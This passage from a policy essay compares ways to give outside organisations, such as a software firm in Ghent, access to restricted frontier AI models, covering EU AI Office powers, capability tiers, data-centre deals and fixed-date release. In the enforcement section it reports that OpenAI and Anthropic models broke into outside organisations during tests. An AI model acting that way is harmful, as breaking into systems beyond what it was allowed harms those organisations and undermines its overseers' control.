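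None of this would get the company in Ghent a model. Businesses that build on a model can complain to the AI Office, but only about a breach of the Act, which does not oblige developers to accept customers. In an emergency the Commission can keep a model off the European market, so its powers are better suited to denying access than providing it. Even ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had to negotiate for Mythos 5. It got the model in September, three months after selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). It had received OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra earlier, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026).

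The procedure is still worth copying. The Commission must give Anthropic reasons and a hearing, and Anthropic could reasonably owe the same to applicants it rejects.

Europe's experience also shows how hard enforcement is. The enforcement powers took effect on 2 August, when *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the staff of the unit that evaluates models at 36. By October the Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their models had broken into outside organisations during tests. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) called this the first test of the rules. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the Office found them insufficient. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers doubt the Act covers models still in testing, because it exempts research.

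Martino Lena (2026) objects in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* that developers still partly decide for themselves what "safe" and "frontier" mean. Published admission criteria have the same problem, because a developer can write them so narrowly that almost nobody qualifies, or reserve the right to refuse anyone. An appeal panel would need the power to overrule the developer and enough security expertise to use that power well. If the panel admitted the wrong applicant, the developer could later close the account, but the applicant might already have found flaws to exploit.

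### Access graded by capability

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes that public bodies sort AI systems into three tiers. Tier 1, for learning, would contain deliberately limited systems that anyone could use anonymously or whose weights anyone could download. Tier 2, for research and development, would require identity checks and monitoring that become stricter as systems become more capable. Tier 3 would cover frontier systems, which only vetted organisations could use, for approved purposes and without holding the weights.

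Each system gets four scores from 1 to 3, for its capability, its autonomy, the stakes in the field where people use it, and its declared use and safety record. Its tier is the highest of the four:

*T* = max(*T*<sub>C</sub>, *T*<sub>A</sub>, *T*<sub>D</sub>, *T*<sub>S</sub>).

A moderately capable coding agent that works for long periods with authority over other systems might score 2, 3, 2 and 2, which would put it in Tier 3. A developer could not lower the tier by calling a powerful model educational. Mythos would reach Tier 3 on capability alone.

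Grading access answers the fifth step of the argument, because governments would not have to choose between control and wide release for every model at once. But it deliberately brings about the third step by giving public bodies the power to decide who may use the best models. Toh and Jain want national AI safety institutes to run the system and an international body to publish the criteria, as the Internet Engineering Task Force does for internet protocols. The comparison is weak, because the task force writes specifications that anyone may implement and does not decide who may go online.

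Toh and Jain concede that their system would concentrate capability in fewer hands and that weights would still leak. They also expect some developers in some countries to publish their weights anyway, which is the most damaging objection to the system. By November, both an attacker and a company waiting for Tier 3 approval could have downloaded Moonshot's comparable Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Under the proposal, the company in Ghent could have used weaker models straight away in April and applied to its national institute for access to Mythos. The proposal sets no deadline for an answer and doesn't make clear whether a model ever moves to a lower tier. Toh and Jain describe Tier 3 as systems "at or near the frontier", which suggests that Mythos would leave that tier once much better models existed. But they also want tests for dangerous abilities to settle most cases near the boundary, and an old model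 can remain dangerous. The company might therefore need approval for a few months or for as long as it used the model.

### Data centres in exchange for access

The fourth proposal relies on a bargain rather than a regulator. Leicht suggests that American allies offer cheap energy and good terms for building data centres in return for contracts that guarantee them access to frontier models. He said in an interview with the non-profit 80,000 Hours that this access should match what the American commercial market gets, so if Fable 5 went on sale in the United States, it would also go on sale in the host country.

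He thinks a country that could offer a gigawatt of capacity within one to two years would have a good chance of getting such a deal, because developers are short of computing power. He would prefer countries to negotiate with the companies rather than with the US government, which brought food safety standards into talks with Britain over a technology deal.

This is the most direct answer to the fourth step. Like the countries that gave up nuclear weapons, the host gets something in return for not building its own frontier model. Leicht estimates that a joint project by several allies to build one would cost about $500 billion over four years.

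The host could enforce the contract itself by cutting off electricity to the company's data centre if the company broke its promise. If the US government restricted exports, the company would have a reason to lobby for an exception. Both the threat and the reason to lobby depend on the data centre being worth more to the company than whatever it gains by breaking the promise.

According to Leicht, no such deal yet contains a guarantee of this kind. Building data centres also takes time. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), where Leicht is a fellow, expects the gigawatt projects planned in Australia and France to "at best match what industry leaders built years earlier". If Belgium had signed a deal in April 2026, a data centre that took 18 to 24 months to build would open between October 2027 and April 2028. A country without spare energy would have little to offer in such a deal.

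The guarantee also would not cover the model the company in Ghent wants. The guarantee would have secured access to Fable 5 on 9 June, but European customers got it that day anyway. Leicht says access to a restricted programme would also require the host and its companies to meet security standards. He expects the US government to set these standards and expects them to cover links with China.

### Release on a fixed date

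A developer could also promise that everyone will be able to use a restricted model from a set date, say six months after selected defenders get it. The weights would stay on the developer's computers, but customers would no longer need approval to use the model without the extra safeguards. A voluntary promise would be easy to break, so a statute or a regulator would probably have to enforce the date.

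The promise weakens the first and fourth steps because it shortens the time insiders have an advantage. Suppose unrestricted use of a model is worth $1 billion a year to an outsider for two years, and stealing the weights takes three months. A successful thief gains 21 months of use, worth $1.75 billion, so an attempt with a 10% chance of success is worth up to $175 million. If the developer opens the model to everyone after six months, the thief gains only three months, and the same attempt is worth $25 million. The calculation leaves out the value of the weights themselves, which a government might still want to use the model in secret.

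A fixed date also helps attackers. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Leicht objected to a plan for open models that stay four months behind the frontier, because it would put Americans "on a clock for every defensive operation". The same objection applies to a fixed date, since terrorists could wait for it. He also thought the plan would leave developers too little time to earn money from their best models. This matters less for delayed hosted release, because the developer would still be the only seller of its model.

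Nobody can know in advance how long defenders will need. Under the formula for a defender-first window, six months is too short for most defenders in a group that averages a year. A regulator could postpone the release if tests showed a serious danger, but outsiders would then depend on an official's decision again.

Under a fixed date, the company in Ghent would get the full model on 7 October without applying, one day after Anthropic actually opened applications, but attackers would get it the same day. If the company took a week to find the flaws in its software and a month to repair them, and hospitals took three months to install the update, patients' records would be exposed until the middle of February 2027. If an appeal panel had admitted the company on 21 May, hospitals would have finished by the end of September, before attackers got the model. A fixed date therefore works much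 better for small defenders if they can also apply early.

### If a government orders a cut-off

The table compares the five arrangements, assuming that each had been in force when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

| Arrangement | Step it answers | Who would enforce it | What the Ghent company gets, and when | If the US government orders a cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty not to discriminate | Second | A US regulator, states and injured customers | Equal terms once admitted, from October; earlier only if it won a case | The duty gives way |
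| Published criteria and appeal | Second and fourth | A panel that can overrule the developer | A decision by 21 April, or by 21 May after an appeal | Access stops, unless the rules also bind the government |
| Access graded by capability | Fifth | National AI safety institutes | Weaker models at once; Mythos after vetting, with no deadline | A European institute cannot make an American company serve it |
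| Data centres for access | Fourth | The host country and the courts | Fable 5 on 9 June; Mythos only with a separate security agreement | The developer has a reason to lobby for an exception |
| Release on a fixed date | First and fourth | A statute or regulator | Mythos on 7 October, along with attackers | The order overrides the date |

An order like the Commerce Department's letter of 12 June would defeat most of these protections. Ramzanali and Rajan's draft states that it does not require a developer to obstruct compliance with the law. The AI Office could fine a developer for refusing to give the Office access to a model, but the developer might prefer a European fine to American criminal penalties. The Office also could not order the developer to serve a hospital supplier.

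Leicht's deals are the only arrangement under which a cut-off would hurt an American company with influence in Washington. But he accepts that the June shutdown would not have broken a promise of equal treatment, because Americans lost Fable 5 too. The return of Mythos 5 would have tested such a promise better, because at first only American organisations regained access. A deal that covered restricted models would have given Anthropic a contractual reason to press for its European customers' access. A host government could also try to seize the data centre and the weights inside it, which would start the kind of contest the deal was meant to prevent.

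Losing access to the model does less harm to a company that needs it mainly to find flaws than to one that uses it every day. If the company in Ghent had gained access on 21 May and scanned its code within a week, it would have had its list of flaws two weeks before the June letter, and no order could have taken that list away. It would still need the model again for the next version of its software.
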